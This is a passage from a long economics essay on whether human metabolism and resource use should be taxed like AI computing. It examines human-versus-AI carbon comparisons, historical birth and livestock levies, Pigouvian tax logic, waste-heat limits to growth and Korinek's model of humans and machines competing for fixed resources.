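*MADP* (2026), a study of AI systems that process invoices, uses a boundary in between. It allots each office worker 3.5 kilograms a day for commuting, heating, cooling and equipment, and leaves out the rest of the worker's life. Cheung, Kaul and colleagues (2025) compared people and language models on programming problems. They counted only a laptop for the human, drawing about 4 watts, which is even less than Tomlinson and colleagues' laptop. By that measure, GPT-4 used about 33 times as much energy as the human. The table below applies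 these boundaries to the same 250-word page and the same 2.2 grams for the machine, assuming an eight-hour working day.

| Counted for the human writer | Grams per page | Human divided by machine |
|---|---|---|
| Whole footprint of a US resident | 1,400 | about 640 |
| Commuting and office | about 365 | about 165 |
| Desktop computer, 200 W | 72 | 33 |
| Laptop, 75 W | 27 | 12 |
| Laptop, 4 W | about 1.4 | about 0.65 |

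In the last row the machine emits more than the human. The 2.2-gram figure is also out of date. *The environmental impact of ICT* (2026) cites Google's report that the carbon footprint of its median Gemini text prompt fell 44-fold in a year. But an AI agent that uses 150 watt-hours on one delegated task would emit about 59 grams on the average US grid.

Tomlinson and colleagues note that prompting the AI also takes human time. By their method, an American who spends a minute writing the prompt and a few seconds waiting accounts for 30 grams, about 15 times as much as the AI. If those 30 grams count towards the machine-written page, the ratio falls from 640 to about 44. Another minute spent reading the result would roughly halve that. By this method, most of the footprint of AI writing comes from the human user, and a firm could reduce it most easily by removing people from the process.

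### Average and marginal attribution

Average attribution divides a total footprint among all the activities it supports, while marginal attribution counts only what changes when one more of something happens. Dividing a person's annual footprint into hourly shares is average attribution, so the result doesn't show what would be saved if a machine did the work. If a machine writes the page, the writer still eats, heats a home and may well have the laptop on anyway. The machine adds 2.2 grams and nearly all of the writer's 1,400 grams remain, since the full amount would be saved only if the writer did not exist.

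Replacing a worker can still save some resources. An office worker who loses the job stops commuting, and the firm may close the building. The worker also buys less without the wage, though whoever receives the money instead will spend or invest it. The writer also has the hour free and, as Krohn remarks, might spend it driving. An accurate estimate of the saving would have to include all these changes, and the total could be negative.

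Ren and colleagues defend average attribution by arguing that an employer effectively rents part of a person's life, so everything the person uses during working hours should count toward the work's footprint. They compare this with pay, since firms pay for more than the calories a worker burns while typing. They argue that a narrower count would let companies ignore resources that their workforce depends on.

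This is a reasonable way to divide responsibility for past emissions. Every tonne has to be assigned to someone, and a firm with ten thousand employees should perhaps report more than the emissions from its laptops. But the comparison with pay supports more than one figure. A wage also has to cover nights, weekends and holidays, so one could assign the whole year's footprint to about 1,800 working hours, which would make every human figure nearly five times as high. Neither method shows what would happen if a machine took over the work, which is what a reader is likely to have in mind when Ren and colleagues write of the "potential benefit of switching from humans to LLMs".

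Critics made related objections from the start. Sasha Luccioni of the AI company Hugging Face, whose work on BLOOM had supplied some of the data, called the approach flawed in VentureBeat's *How much energy does AI use compared to humans*. She also said that companies keep the most important figures secret. A commentator in the International Society for Industrial Ecology's *Flawed 'LCA' study on AI gives false impression* objected to the method more than to the results, and warned that people could easily use the headline ratio to play down AI's impact. Tomlinson told UC Irvine that none of the discussion had persuaded him the core analysis was wrong. The published paper states that it leaves out job losses and rebound effects, which are increases in use when something becomes cheaper.

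*Misinformation by Omission* (2025) cites guidance from the International Telecommunication Union and a business council on sustainability about claims that a technology avoids emissions. The guidance requires anyone making such a claim to describe what would have happened without the technology, trace its consequences and allow for rebound. A human-to-AI ratio doesn't include any of these steps.

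Economy-wide estimates can show AI raising emissions even when the ratios show a saving per task. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) adds AI to a standard model of the economy and climate. It finds that, with weak climate policy, AI would raise annual emissions in 2100 by almost a quarter, from 61.8 to 76.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. Some applications cut emissions in the model, but the growing stock of computing equipment adds more. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026) takes a similar view of rebound, in which growing use offsets savings per task, but it attributes those savings to "replacing human inefficiency with AI", which treats a person's need for food and shelter as a fault in a production process.

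A carbon tax would charge an American for all 15 tonnes a year, or 750 dollars at 50 dollars a tonne, however much that person wrote, so none of these ratios would affect it. While people earn wages, they can pass on part of the tax in the price of their work. If machines take over the writing, writers still owe the tax but have no wage to pay it from.

### The energy it takes to "train a human"

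Sam Altman brought the comparison to a much wider audience on 20 February 2026 in New Delhi, when an interviewer asked him about ChatGPT's energy use. He answered that training a human also takes a lot of energy, since it takes 20 years of life and all the food a person eats in that time (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI’s massive electricity usage*). He also counted the evolution of the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived. He said it would be fair to compare the energy a trained AI uses to answer a question with the energy a human uses, and that AI had "probably" caught up on that measure.

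Feeding a person for 20 years at the adult rate of 2.9 kilowatt-hours a day would take about 21,000 kilowatt-hours, though a child eats less. Training GPT-3 took about 60 times as much, or 1,287,000 kilowatt-hours, by the figure Tomlinson and colleagues use. But an American's total primary energy use over 20 years is about 1,760,000 kilowatt-hours, which is more than GPT-3's training took. GPT-3 dates from 2020, and later models have taken far more energy to train, but one model can answer questions for hundreds of millions of people.

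Nobody has settled how to spread that training over a model's answers. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026) lists it as an open dispute, because final training runs use only a minority of a developer's research computing and outsiders can't check how much text a model will produce in its lifetime. The dispute also covers models that learn from other models' output, which resembles schooling. Ren and colleagues left out the human's education and gave no separate figure for the model's training, which they thought their generous allowance for hardware would cover.

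Altman's published figure for his preferred measure is 0.34 watt-hours per query, which a human body uses in about ten seconds. Counting the whole body, a person who thinks about a question for a minute therefore uses more energy than the query, but the body would have used nearly all of that energy anyway.

*Altman's AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, 2026) reports that Sridhar Vembu, chief scientist of the software company Zoho, did not want to see technology equated with human beings. His objection also applies to how the energy is counted. OpenAI spends energy training a model only so that it will answer questions, whereas parents would feed a child for 20 years even if machines answered every question. Counting that food as energy used to produce intelligence assumes that people exist for the sake of their output.

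### Charges on having children

Local governments in China fined parents for births beyond the permitted number, and from the early 2000s collected the money as a "social maintenance fee". Officials described the fee as a way to regulate the use of natural resources, protect the environment and compensate the state for public services. Provinces set their own rates, usually as a multiple of average local income, so the fee did not vary with what a child used. In 2014 the film director Zhang Yimou paid about 7.5 million yuan for three children. Many poorer families could not pay, and officials often refused to register their children, who then had trouble getting schooling and health care.

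China abolished the fee in 2021, because by then its leaders feared having too few young people. A state whose economy no longer depended on human workers would lack that reason to abolish such a fee. The Chinese fee is also the clearest precedent for charging people for the resources a new body is expected to use, on partly environmental grounds, although its main aim was always to limit the population.

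In a letter published in the *Medical Journal of Australia* in December 2007, Barry Walters, an obstetric physician in Perth, suggested a charge based on carbon alone. Parents with more than two children would pay at least 5,000 Australian dollars at each further birth and up to 800 dollars a year after that. The money would pay for planting enough trees to offset the child's emissions, and users of contraception would earn carbon credits. Walters appealed to the principle that the polluter pays. He wrote that every Australian newborn would emit greenhouse gases for about 80 years, through breathing as well as consumption, and he criticised the government for paying parents a bonus of about 4,000 dollars per birth.

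Breath adds no net carbon dioxide to the air, so that part of Walters's reasoning was wrong. His price was not extreme. Australians then emitted about 18 tonnes of carbon dioxide each a year, so his yearly charge of 800 dollars comes to roughly 44 dollars a tonne, nearly twice the rate at which Australia introduced a short-lived carbon price in 2012. Under a carbon tax, a household that insulates its home pays less, but Walters's levy used an average and would have charged a frugal family as much as a wasteful one. If the country also taxed fuel, the family would pay twice for the same emissions.

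Garry Egger, a health researcher in Sydney, supported Walters in the same journal. The Australian Family Association ridiculed the idea of blaming babies for global warming. No government adopted Walters's proposal, and in July 2008 Australia raised the baby bonus to 5,000 dollars.

Paul Murtaugh and Michael Schlax's *Reproduction and the carbon legacies of individuals* (2009) offers a basis for such levies that looks stronger, but a tax based on it would collect several times for the same tonne. The paper assigns half of each child's emissions to each parent, a quarter of each grandchild's to each grandparent, and so on. A tonne that a child emits therefore counts in full against the child, again against the two parents together, and again against the four grandparents. If US emissions per person stayed constant, one child would add about 9,400 tonnes to a woman's total, 5.7 times what she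 would emit in her own lifetime. The method may still help someone thinking about the long-run effects of having a child.

### Air fares by weight

The philosopher Peter Singer argued for charging airline passengers by body weight in *Weigh More, Pay More* (2012). He described a slight woman at an airport who paid extra for what he guessed was about 40 kilograms of luggage. A man who looked at least 40 kilograms heavier than her paid nothing extra, because his bags were under the limit. An aircraft burns as much additional fuel to carry a kilogram of passenger as a kilogram of luggage.

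Singer took his figures from Tony Webber, a former chief economist of the airline Qantas, who suggested a standard weight of 75 kilograms, with a surcharge above it and a discount below. On a return flight from Sydney to London, a passenger weighing 100 kilograms would pay 29 dollars more and one weighing 50 kilograms would pay 29 dollars less. In response to the objection that many people can't control their weight, Singer said that the surcharge recovers a cost other passengers would otherwise bear and is not a punishment. He also said that flying, unlike health care, is not a human right.

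In 2012, Samoa Air, a small Pacific airline, began charging passengers by the kilogram for their combined body and baggage weight. Its chief executive said that planes run on weight, not seats. The practice attracted worldwide attention, but the large airlines did not adopt it, and Samoa Air closed after a few years.

In 2008, by contrast, the Canadian Transportation Agency ordered the country's main airlines to stop charging for a second seat on domestic flights when a passenger needed one because of a disability, including disabling obesity. It estimated that this would cost Air Canada about 77 cents per ticket if spread over all passengers. The Supreme Court declined to hear the airlines' appeal. The fuel and space cost the same under either rule, so regulators are deciding who should pay for them.

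Unlike an energy tax on human bodies, Webber's surcharge applies only to the difference from a standard human being, so a passenger of average weight pays nothing extra. People can also avoid the surcharge by not flying, whereas they could not avoid a tax on the energy their bodies need. Singer's remark about human rights suggests that his argument would not apply to food or heating, even though those require energy too.

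### Making people smaller

In *Human Engineering and Climate Change* (2012), the philosophers Matthew Liao, Anders Sandberg and Rebecca Roache considered changing human bodies instead of charging people for their footprint. One suggestion was to make people smaller. They calculated that reducing average height in the United States by 15 centimetres would reduce body mass by 21% for men and 25% for women, and metabolic rates by about 15% and 18%. Smaller people eat less, need less cloth and use less fuel when they drive. Parents might choose embryos likely to grow into shorter adults, or doctors might use hormones to end a child's growth earlier.

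The energy saving would be small. Cutting the body's 120 watts by 15 to 18% would save about 20 watts, while the average American uses about 10,000 watts for all purposes. If the energy used by the whole food system fell in proportion, that would save roughly another 70 watts. The savings in farmland and methane might matter more, but changes in diet could achieve much of them without altering anyone's height.

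Liao and his colleagues wanted the changes to be voluntary, perhaps encouraged by tax breaks or subsidised health care. Liao also suggested that if each family had a fixed emissions allowance, it could choose to have one large child, two medium-sized ones or three small ones. Critics objected to altering children for a purpose the children had not accepted, and the climate campaigner Bill McKibben called the ideas some of the worst climate solutions anyone had offered. No government has adopted the proposals.

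A per-unit tax on food energy would create the same incentive without any programme of human engineering. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, a person whose body used 20 watts less would save about 17 dollars a year, too little to influence anybody. At 100 times that rate, the saving would be 1,700 dollars a year, and parents with little property might seriously consider engineering their children to need less energy. The engineered person would still need about 100 watts and would owe tax on all of it.

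### Taxes on livestock emissions

Farming produces about half of New Zealand's greenhouse gas emissions, much of it methane belched by cattle and sheep. In 2003 the government proposed a small levy on farmers to raise about 8.4 million New Zealand dollars a year for research into these gases. Farmers called it the "fart tax" and protested until the government withdrew it.

A Labour government proposed a larger plan in October 2022. From 2025, farmers would pay for their methane emissions, which officials would calculate from their animals and production. The revenue would go back to farming as research money and rewards for cutting emissions. A partnership of farm groups, Māori landowners and officials had recommended a starting price of no more than 11 cents per kilogram of methane. At 11 cents, a dairy cow that produces about 90 kilograms a year would cost its farmer roughly 10 dollars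 a year.

Farm groups said New Zealand's proposed charge on livestock emissions would close sheep and beef farms and move production to countries with higher emissions per kilogram of meat, while climate campaigners thought the price too low to change much. The government that came to power in 2023 kept farming out of the country's emissions trading scheme in 2024. In October 2025 it lowered the 2050 methane target and ruled out a methane tax, so no charge on livestock emissions ever took effect.

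Denmark went further in June 2024, when its government agreed on a livestock tax with farming, industry, union and conservation groups. A majority in parliament backed it that November. The tax is due to start in 2030, so no farmer has paid it as of late 2026. The rate is to be 300 kroner (about 40 euros) per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, rising to 750 kroner in 2035. A deduction equal to 60% of the average emissions for each type of animal reduces the average charge to 120 kroner a tonne in 2030 and 300 in 2035. A farmer would then pay 672 kroner in 2030 and 1,680 in 2035 for a dairy cow that emits 5.6 tonnes a year, but would still save the full rate for each further tonne cut.

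The Danish deduction resembles an allowance for basic needs because it leaves most of an ordinary cow's emissions untaxed. But Danish politicians chose it to protect farmers' incomes and help farms survive, since farmers pay the tax and cows own nothing.

A farmer keeps cattle to earn money and can respond to the tax by changing their feed, breeding animals that emit less, charging more for milk or keeping fewer cows. A smaller herd is one of the tax's intended results. A person taxed on their own metabolism has no owner to pay the tax and no customers to pass it on to. If a tax on metabolism led to fewer people, through poverty or because couples could not afford children, that would be a harm to weigh against any environmental gain.

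The gases also differ. Livestock taxes apply to methane and nitrous oxide but, like emissions inventories, exclude the carbon dioxide that animals breathe out.

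## Does a human body do a harm that such a tax would correct?

The second premise of the tax argument is that harm or scarcity justifies a uniform charge on each unit of a resource. Feeding, housing and warming a human body does some harm, but most of it comes from how people now produce food and power, and better methods could remove it. The harm that clean technology cannot remove is waste heat, which would matter only if the world used many times as much energy as it does today. Scarcity could hurt humans far more, but it would do so by raising prices, which does not justify a corrective tax.

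### How Pigou's rule sets the rate

A Pigouvian tax equals the damage that one more unit does. Suppose a kilowatt-hour costs 10 cents to generate and its smoke does 4 cents of damage to people downwind. At a price of 10 cents, customers buy every kilowatt-hour worth at least that much to them, including some that are worth only 11 cents but cost society 14. A 4-cent tax stops these purchases and leaves the ones worth more than 14 cents.

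The rate does not depend on how much anyone uses. A household that uses 20,000 kilowatt-hours a year pays 800 dollars in tax and one that uses 200 pays 8 dollars, because the first does a hundred times the damage. If the power company fits filters that cut the damage to half a cent per kilowatt-hour, the right tax also falls to half a cent, and the heavier user owes 100 dollars for the same electricity. If the company switches to a source that does no damage, the right tax is zero. Keeping the 4-cent tax would then do harm, because customers would give up electricity that is worth 12 cents to them and costs only 10 to make. Economists want to correct a price that is "well below social marginal costs", in the words of CORE Econ's *Market successes and failures*, and heavy use of something whose price already covers its full cost is not a mistake of that kind.

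A tax may have nothing to correct even when a harm is real. Offsetting Behaviour's *externalities primer* (2012) gives the example of a shirt that causes an onlooker displeasure worth 100 dollars, when its wearer would have changed it for 20. Together they lose 80 dollars, so economists call the harm Pareto-relevant, meaning that some change could leave one person better off and nobody worse off. If the wearer would not have changed for less than 500 dollars, no such change exists. Much of what a body needs is like the second case. Nobody would give up eating for the value of the damage done by growing a basic diet, so a tax on that part of consumption transfers money without reducing the harm.

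### Carbon

Greenhouse gases do serious harm, and a tonne does the same harm whoever emits it. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster et al., 2026) reports that emissions averaged a record 54.6 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year from 2015 to 2024, and that human-caused warming reached 1.37 °C in 2025. In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency put the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide at about 190 dollars, though other estimates run from a few tens of dollars to more than a thousand. A tax of 190 dollars a tonne would charge the average person, who emits 6.5 tonnes a year, about 1,200 dollars a year, and a 10-kilowatt digital mind on today's average grid about 7,600.

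Most of the human's bill comes from power stations, vehicles, boilers and factories, and it would shrink as they stopped burning fossil fuels. The food system's two tonnes of emissions per person would last longer and cost 380 dollars a year. Breathing adds no net carbon dioxide, so it would add nothing to the bill.

Some food emissions come from living things and are hard to remove. Microbes in the stomachs of cattle and sheep make methane as they digest grass, and feed additives suppress only part of it. Microbes in flooded rice fields also make methane, though farmers can cut it considerably by draining the fields for part of the season. People could give up beef and rice, but they would still need protein, and crops need nitrogen to make it. Soil microbes turn roughly 1% of the nitrogen that farmers apply into nitrous oxide, which over a century warms the planet about 273 times as much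 as the same mass of carbon dioxide.

But the minimum is small. Sixty grams of protein a day contains about 3.5 kilograms of nitrogen a year. If crops took up half the nitrogen in the fields, farmers would have to apply 7 kilograms, and the soil would release about 0.11 kilograms of nitrous oxide. That would cause as much warming as about 30 kilograms of carbon dioxide, or about 6 dollars of damage a year. Nitrogen that washes into rivers would add a little more.

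The damage per tonne may rise as the planet warms, but the cost of removing carbon dioxide from the air limits how high a sensible tax can go. If a facility could remove a tonne for 500 dollars, a person could cancel the effect of those 30 kilograms for 15 dollars a year. A digital mind that ran on solar power might owe a few cents, so the human would pay hundreds of times as much. But a carbon tax can take most of what people own only if their bills are large, and 15 dollars a year is a small bill no matter how little the digital mind owes.

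### Water and land

The harm from using water depends on where it comes from. Taking a litre from a river in flood harms nobody, but pumping a litre from an aquifer that people are emptying faster than rain refills it lowers the water in neighbours' wells and leaves less for later users. Suppose 1,000 farms share such an aquifer, and each cubic metre one farm pumps raises every other farm's costs by a hundredth of a cent. The right tax there is about 10 cents per cubic metre, which equals the total damage to the other farms. Where rain replaces whatever people take, the right tax is close to zero, so a single worldwide rate per litre would be wrong almost everywhere.

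The harm also depends on what happens to the water after it is used. Households return most of theirs through the drains, whereas crops and cooling towers evaporate it, so a data centre in a dry valley could do more harm per litre than the town next to it. At 10 cents a cubic metre, the 490 cubic metres the world withdraws per person each year would cost 49 dollars, even if all of it came from shrinking aquifers. The one cubic metre a person drinks each year would cost about a dollar to replace with desalinated seawater. Replacing irrigation water far inland would cost much more, so a proper water tax could raise food prices noticeably in some regions.

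Land use does most of its damage when people first clear the land. Cutting down a hectare of tropical forest can release several hundred tonnes of carbon dioxide and destroys wildlife habitat. Pigou's rule would place a heavy charge on clearing and none on a flat in a century-old city block. Some continuing use also does harm, because a pasture that would otherwise grow back into forest keeps wildlife out while cattle graze there. A yearly charge on such land would be defensible, and it would depend on what could grow back there, not on the land's area. Digital minds would owe it too if their solar farms stood on land like this.

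Digital minds might also simply dislike how much of the planet humans take up. If every effect on others counted as an externality, that dislike could be a reason to tax people for existing. *Is the price right?*, by the New Zealand consultancy Infometrics, raises the same problem with a tax on people of a race whose looks others dislike, and rejects the tax. It argues that somebody has to decide whose preferences count, and that words like "externality" and "efficiency" can hide that moral choice.

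### Energy and waste heat

The familiar harms of energy use, such as smoke, carbon dioxide or a valley flooded by a dam, come from the energy's source, so the right tax on energy falls as the supply gets cleaner. Heat is different because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, which the planet has to radiate into space.

All human bodies together give off about 10<sup>12</sup> watts of heat, or 120 watts for each of about eight billion people. Spread over the Earth's 5.1×10<sup>14</sup> square metres, that is 0.002 watts per square metre. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, put the heat from all present energy use at about 0.04 watts per square metre and the greenhouse effect that humans have added at 2.7.

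| Source of heat | Total power | Per square metre of Earth | Compared with the added greenhouse effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| All human metabolism | 10<sup>12</sup> W | 0.002 W | 0.07% |
| Present energy use | 2×10<sup>13</sup> W | 0.04 W | 1.5% |
| An economy twice as large in energy | 4×10<sup>13</sup> W | 0.08 W | 3% |
| An economy 70 times as large in energy | 1.4×10<sup>15</sup> W | 2.7 W | 100% |

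Balbi and Lingam's simplest formula gives a surface warming of about 0.3 °C for each additional watt per square metre. At that rate, an economy using 4×10<sup>13</sup> watts would warm the Earth by about 0.02 °C, and human metabolism would warm it by less than a thousandth of a degree. The formula leaves out feedbacks such as melting ice, which could double or triple the warming. Balbi and Lingam compared it with a climate simulation of heavily industrialised regions, and it gave 0.36 °C while the simulation gave 0.44 to 0.54 °C.

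The figure for metabolism is too high as a measure of harm. Crops store energy from sunlight, most of which would have warmed the ground anyway, so a body fed on crops adds almost no extra heat. Food made with nuclear or fossil electricity would add heat.

Solar power has a similar but smaller advantage. It adds heat only because dark panels absorb sunlight that the ground would have reflected. Balbi and Lingam calculate that a perfect panel would add about 0.3 watts for every watt it supplied. Real panels convert only about a fifth of the sunlight, so by the same reasoning they would add about 1.5 watts for each watt of electricity, while a nuclear plant releases about three.

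The price of carbon gives a rough price for waste heat. A tonne of carbon dioxide traps about 400,000 kilowatt-hours of heat in the century after its release, while a kilowatt-hour of waste heat warms the planet once and soon escapes. If the tonne does 190 dollars of damage, the kilowatt-hour does about 0.05 cents of damage. The figure might be 0.1 cents, because economists give less weight to damage in the distant future and most of the tonne's heat comes later than the kilowatt-hour's. At 0.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, the tax on the average person's whole energy use would be 21 dollars a year. A 10-kilowatt digital mind would owe 88 dollars a year and a 2-watt mind 2 cents. At present levels of energy use, a tax set to correct for waste heat would be too low to threaten anybody's property.

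### When heat could limit growth

Waste heat could become a serious problem if energy use kept growing. *Practical Applications of Cosmology to Human Society* (2014) puts the warming it causes today at less than 0.1 °C and suggests that this could reach about 3 °C within a few hundred years. Balbi and Lingam write that a rapid warming of 6 °C might be enough to make ecosystems collapse worldwide, and that at about 42 °C the planet would begin to lose its water to space. They conclude that if energy use grew by 1% a year, the Earth would become uninhabitable within about 1,000 years of the start of that growth, which they date to around 1800.

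Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, get a much earlier date by assuming faster growth. They calculate when waste heat would bring Earth's surface to the boiling point of water, which would take a 22,000-fold increase in energy use. With exponential growth, the time required is roughly the natural logarithm of that increase, about 10, divided by the annual growth rate. That gives 1,000 years at 1% growth, 333 at 3% and 67 at 15%.

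The 67-year figure applies the recent growth rate of data centres' electricity use, 15 per cent, to all the energy the world uses, and is not a forecast. Growing at that rate from the 415 terawatt-hours they used in 2024, data centres alone would take about 107 years to reach the same level. Nachtrieb and Smith list things that could slow the growth much sooner, including electricity prices and more efficient computers. Smith works for the rocket company Blue Origin, and the paper presents collecting solar energy in space as the obvious next step.

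Warming would harm humans long before the oceans boiled. By Balbi and Lingam's formula, 6 °C of warming would take about 10<sup>16</sup> watts, some 500 times present energy use. Energy use would reach that level in a little over 300 years if it grew 2% a year, and in about 45 years at 15%. A fast-growing digital economy could therefore reach it within a human lifetime if it stayed on Earth.

In such a world the second premise would be true for energy. One more watt from a human would do as much harm as one more watt from a digital mind, so Pigou's rule would charge both at the same rate. Heat from the digital economy would make that rate high. If humans still used 2.4 kilowatts each, they would produce about 0.2% of the total, yet a charge of 1 dollar per kilowatt-hour would cost each of them 21,000 dollars a year. A correct Pigouvian tax on heat could therefore impoverish people who had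 done almost nothing to create the problem.

Two things would soften the effect of a heat tax. It would not apply to the metabolism of people who ate ordinary crops, and computers can leave the Earth. Nachtrieb and Smith report that companies are already planning data centres in orbit. If computing in orbit cost a digital mind an extra 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, a heat tax a little above 5 cents would be enough to move most of the digital economy there, so the tax would never need to reach a dollar.

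### Korinek's model of humans and machines

Scarcity could become a problem for humans much sooner than heat. In *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* (2018), the economist Anton Korinek models humans and machines competing for the same resources. Both supply labour, and both absorb goods that sustain them and let them multiply. As he put it in an article from the Darden School of Business, humans consume food and machines absorb electricity, but the economic function is the same.

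The simplest version has one good and one resource in fixed supply, such as land:

*Y* = *T*<sup>α</sup>(*A*<sub>h</sub>*L*<sub>h</sub> + *A*<sub>m</sub>*L*<sub>m</sub>)<sup>1−α</sup>

Here *Y* is output and *T* is the amount of land. *L*<sub>h</sub> and *L*<sub>m</sub> are the numbers of humans and machines, and *A*<sub>h</sub> and *A*<sub>m</sub> are how much work each human and each machine does. Landowners receive a share α of output. Each human needs *s*<sub>h</sub> of the good to survive and be replaced, and each machine needs *s*<sub>m</sub>.

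Machines multiply as long as each one produces more than it uses. As they do, the land gets more crowded and each additional worker produces less, until a machine earns only its upkeep, *s*<sub>m</sub>. A human who does the same work then earns the same amount. If a machine needs 1 unit for upkeep and a human needs 10, the human earns a tenth of what they need to live.

Better machines make workers worse off and landowners better off. If landowners receive half of output, doubling the work each machine does for the same upkeep eventually halves the human wage and doubles total land rent. How humans fare then depends on who owns the land. Korinek shows that if humans own all of it, they can live on the rents, and there can be more of them than in a world without machines. In that case, the machines may be free, but they are "broke". If machines own the land, humans have only their wages.

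Korinek's general result is that as machines keep improving, both human wages and the human population fall towards zero unless one of three conditions holds:

- Machines acquire no property, so that humans keep all the rents.
- Machines have no use for the fixed resources that humans need for their own goods.
- Machines need something that only human labour can help produce.

The middle condition could come close to holding if digital minds lived mostly in orbit and left farmland alone, but on Earth they would want energy of every kind and land for solar panels. The result also requires that resources stay fixed even in the long run, and that machines multiply until they have used up every gain. A later version, *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (Korinek, 2018), uses a model without a tax and identifies the scarcity of resources that nobody can reproduce as the mechanism that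 endangers humanity.

### Why dearer land is not a harm of Pigou's kind

Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, show that the long-run effect of machines on wages depends on whether necessary resources are fixed. If people could build more of everything that workers use, wages might not fall in the long run, because capital would grow along with the number of machines. If a necessary resource such as land is fixed, its owners eventually absorb the gains and real wages fall. Workers can lose even if their pay holds up, because richer buyers will outbid them for housing near the centre of a city.

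They expect the pressure to build slowly. At first machines mainly need things like silicon, which humans hardly use, and people benefit from cheap goods. Later the competition spreads to land and energy. The human population could then shrink without anyone starving, because people may decide they can't afford the space and schooling for enough children to replace themselves. There may be more time than the paper implies, since it states that humanity uses about 0.1% of the solar energy reaching the Earth, but the figures in Nachtrieb and Smith give about 0.01%.

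When machines compete with human workers, the income the workers lose can go to landowners. Suppose 100 workers farm 100 plots, output equals the square root of workers times plots, and workers and landowners each receive half of it. Output is 100, so each group receives 50. If 21 machines that work exactly as humans do then arrive, output rises to 110. The machines earn 9.5, the landowners' income rises to 55 and the human workers' income falls to 45.5. The workers have lost 4.5 and the landowners have gained 5. Korinek and Stiglitz prove that for one additional machine the two amounts are exactly equal.

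This is a pecuniary externality. The machines have not polluted the plots or made anybody less able to work, and the higher rent reflects a real increase in the value of land. A human who rents a plot already pays as much as the next bidder would give for it. A Pigouvian tax makes users pay a cost they would otherwise ignore, and there is no such cost here. The same holds for a human who occupies a flat that could house rows of servers.

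The argument fails where nobody charges for a scarce resource. A farmer who pumps from an open aquifer pays for the electricity but not for the water that others lose, so scarcity does create an ordinary externality there. A tax or a price on the water would correct it by charging every user for the loss that each extra cubic metre causes others.

Korinek and Stiglitz add that price changes can be inefficient when people could not insure against them, and no worker could have bought insurance against the arrival of AI. Everybody would have wanted such insurance behind a "veil of ignorance", before knowing whether they would own land or live on wages. This gives governments an efficiency reason to act. But the insurance would have paid the people whom AI made poorer, so this argument supports compensating them rather than taxing the resources their bodies need.

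Humans could lose their homes and livelihoods even without a resource tax. A tenant whose wage has collapsed and whose landlord has a better offer has to leave, and blocking the tax would not help. Owners are in a stronger position. Suppose the land under a family's house would rent for 5,000 dollars a year, and demand from digital minds raises that to 100,000. The family can stay and pay nothing more, or sell and become rich. But an 80% tax on the land's rental value would cost the family 80,000 dollars a year, although it had done nothing but remain in the same house. The tax would extend to owners a threat that rising prices pose mainly to people without property.

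### The case for taxing rent anyway

Someone who accepts all this can still defend a tax on the rent of land and other fixed resources as a way to raise money, because the tax does not reduce the supply of those resources. If a site earns 30,000 dollars a year and the government takes 20,000, the owner will still rent it to the highest bidder for 30,000, so the site will be used in the same way. Korinek and Stiglitz also argue that a society could use this revenue to compensate workers replaced by machines, and so leave everybody better off. This argument is powerful in an economy where a growing share of income goes to owners of fixed resources.

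The case for taxing rent does not support every tax per unit, however. People build power stations and solar panels, so a tax per kilowatt-hour reduces the energy supply. Only the supply of sunny sites and uranium deposits is fixed. A uniform tax per square metre is not a tax on rent either, because land values differ enormously. Good cropland might rent for 400 dollars a hectare, or 4 cents per square metre. A tax of 1 dollar per square metre would barely affect a data centre on a site worth 100 dollars per square metre a year, but it would be 25 times the cropland's rent. Farmers would abandon fields until food prices had risen enough to cover the tax. At that rate, even the 670 square metres of ordinary grain land that could supply one person's calories would add 670 dollars a year to the cost of staying alive. A real tax on rent would have to vary with the value of each plot and could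 never exceed the plot's rent.

The case for such a tax is that it raises money without reducing output much, which doesn't settle who should receive the money. Korinek and Stiglitz assume that the revenue goes to people who would otherwise lose from automation. If the government instead spent it all on new hardware for digital minds, the tax would be just as efficient, and the family in the example would still owe 80,000 dollars a year.

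## How would the burden fall, and when would it consume what humans own?

Each human would pay far more tax than each digital mind only if digital minds needed far less energy than people do, which they do not on present hardware. Even then, richer people would become poorer but stay secure. The tax would use up the wealth of people whose investments barely cover their living costs, and it would make little difference to people whose savings were going to run out anyway.

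### A worked example

Suppose that ten billion humans use 2 kilowatts each, ten trillion digital minds use 2 watts each, and a government taxes all energy at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. These numbers are invented, though 2 kilowatts is close to what an average person uses today. The two populations together would use about twice as much energy as the world does now. With today's mix of fuels, the tax would be about as heavy as a carbon tax of $230 a tonne.

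A year has 8,760 hours, so each human uses 17,520 kilowatt-hours and owes 876 dollars. Each digital mind uses 17.5 kilowatt-hours and owes 88 cents. The last column of the table shows the same example with minds that need 10 kilowatts each, the central estimate for present hardware.

| | Humans | Digital minds at 2 W | Digital minds at 10 kW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 10 billion | 10 trillion | 2 billion |
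| Tax per head or per mind, per year | $876 | $0.88 | $4,380 |
| Tax from the whole group, per year | $8.76 trillion | $8.76 trillion | $8.76 trillion |

If each digital mind uses 2 watts, each human pays a thousand times as much tax as each mind, but the two groups pay the same total because there are a thousand minds for every human.

At 10 kilowatts the burden reverses, and a digital mind owes five times as much as a human. They would owe the same if the digital mind used 2 kilowatts. The average American, who also uses about 10 kilowatts, would owe the same 4,380 dollars as a 10-kilowatt mind. Ten trillion such minds would need 5,000 times the world's present energy supply, so the last column holds digital minds' total energy use constant and reduces their number to two billion.

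These bills show who owes the tax, but the burden may fall on others. If competition has driven digital minds' earnings down to their running costs, they have nothing left to pay a tax with. Either there will be fewer of them or their products will cost more. If prices rise, humans who buy those products will pay part of the digital minds' 8.76 trillion dollars on top of their own tax. Landowners may lose too, because minds that pay more for energy can afford less rent.

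### Why the same rate weighs more on the poor

A tax is regressive if it takes a larger share of income from poor people than from rich people. Energy taxes are often regressive, even though rich households use more energy. The US Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2007 that a carbon price high enough to cut emissions by 15% would cost a household in the poorest fifth $680 a year, or 3.3% of its income, and a household in the richest fifth $2,180, or 1.7%.

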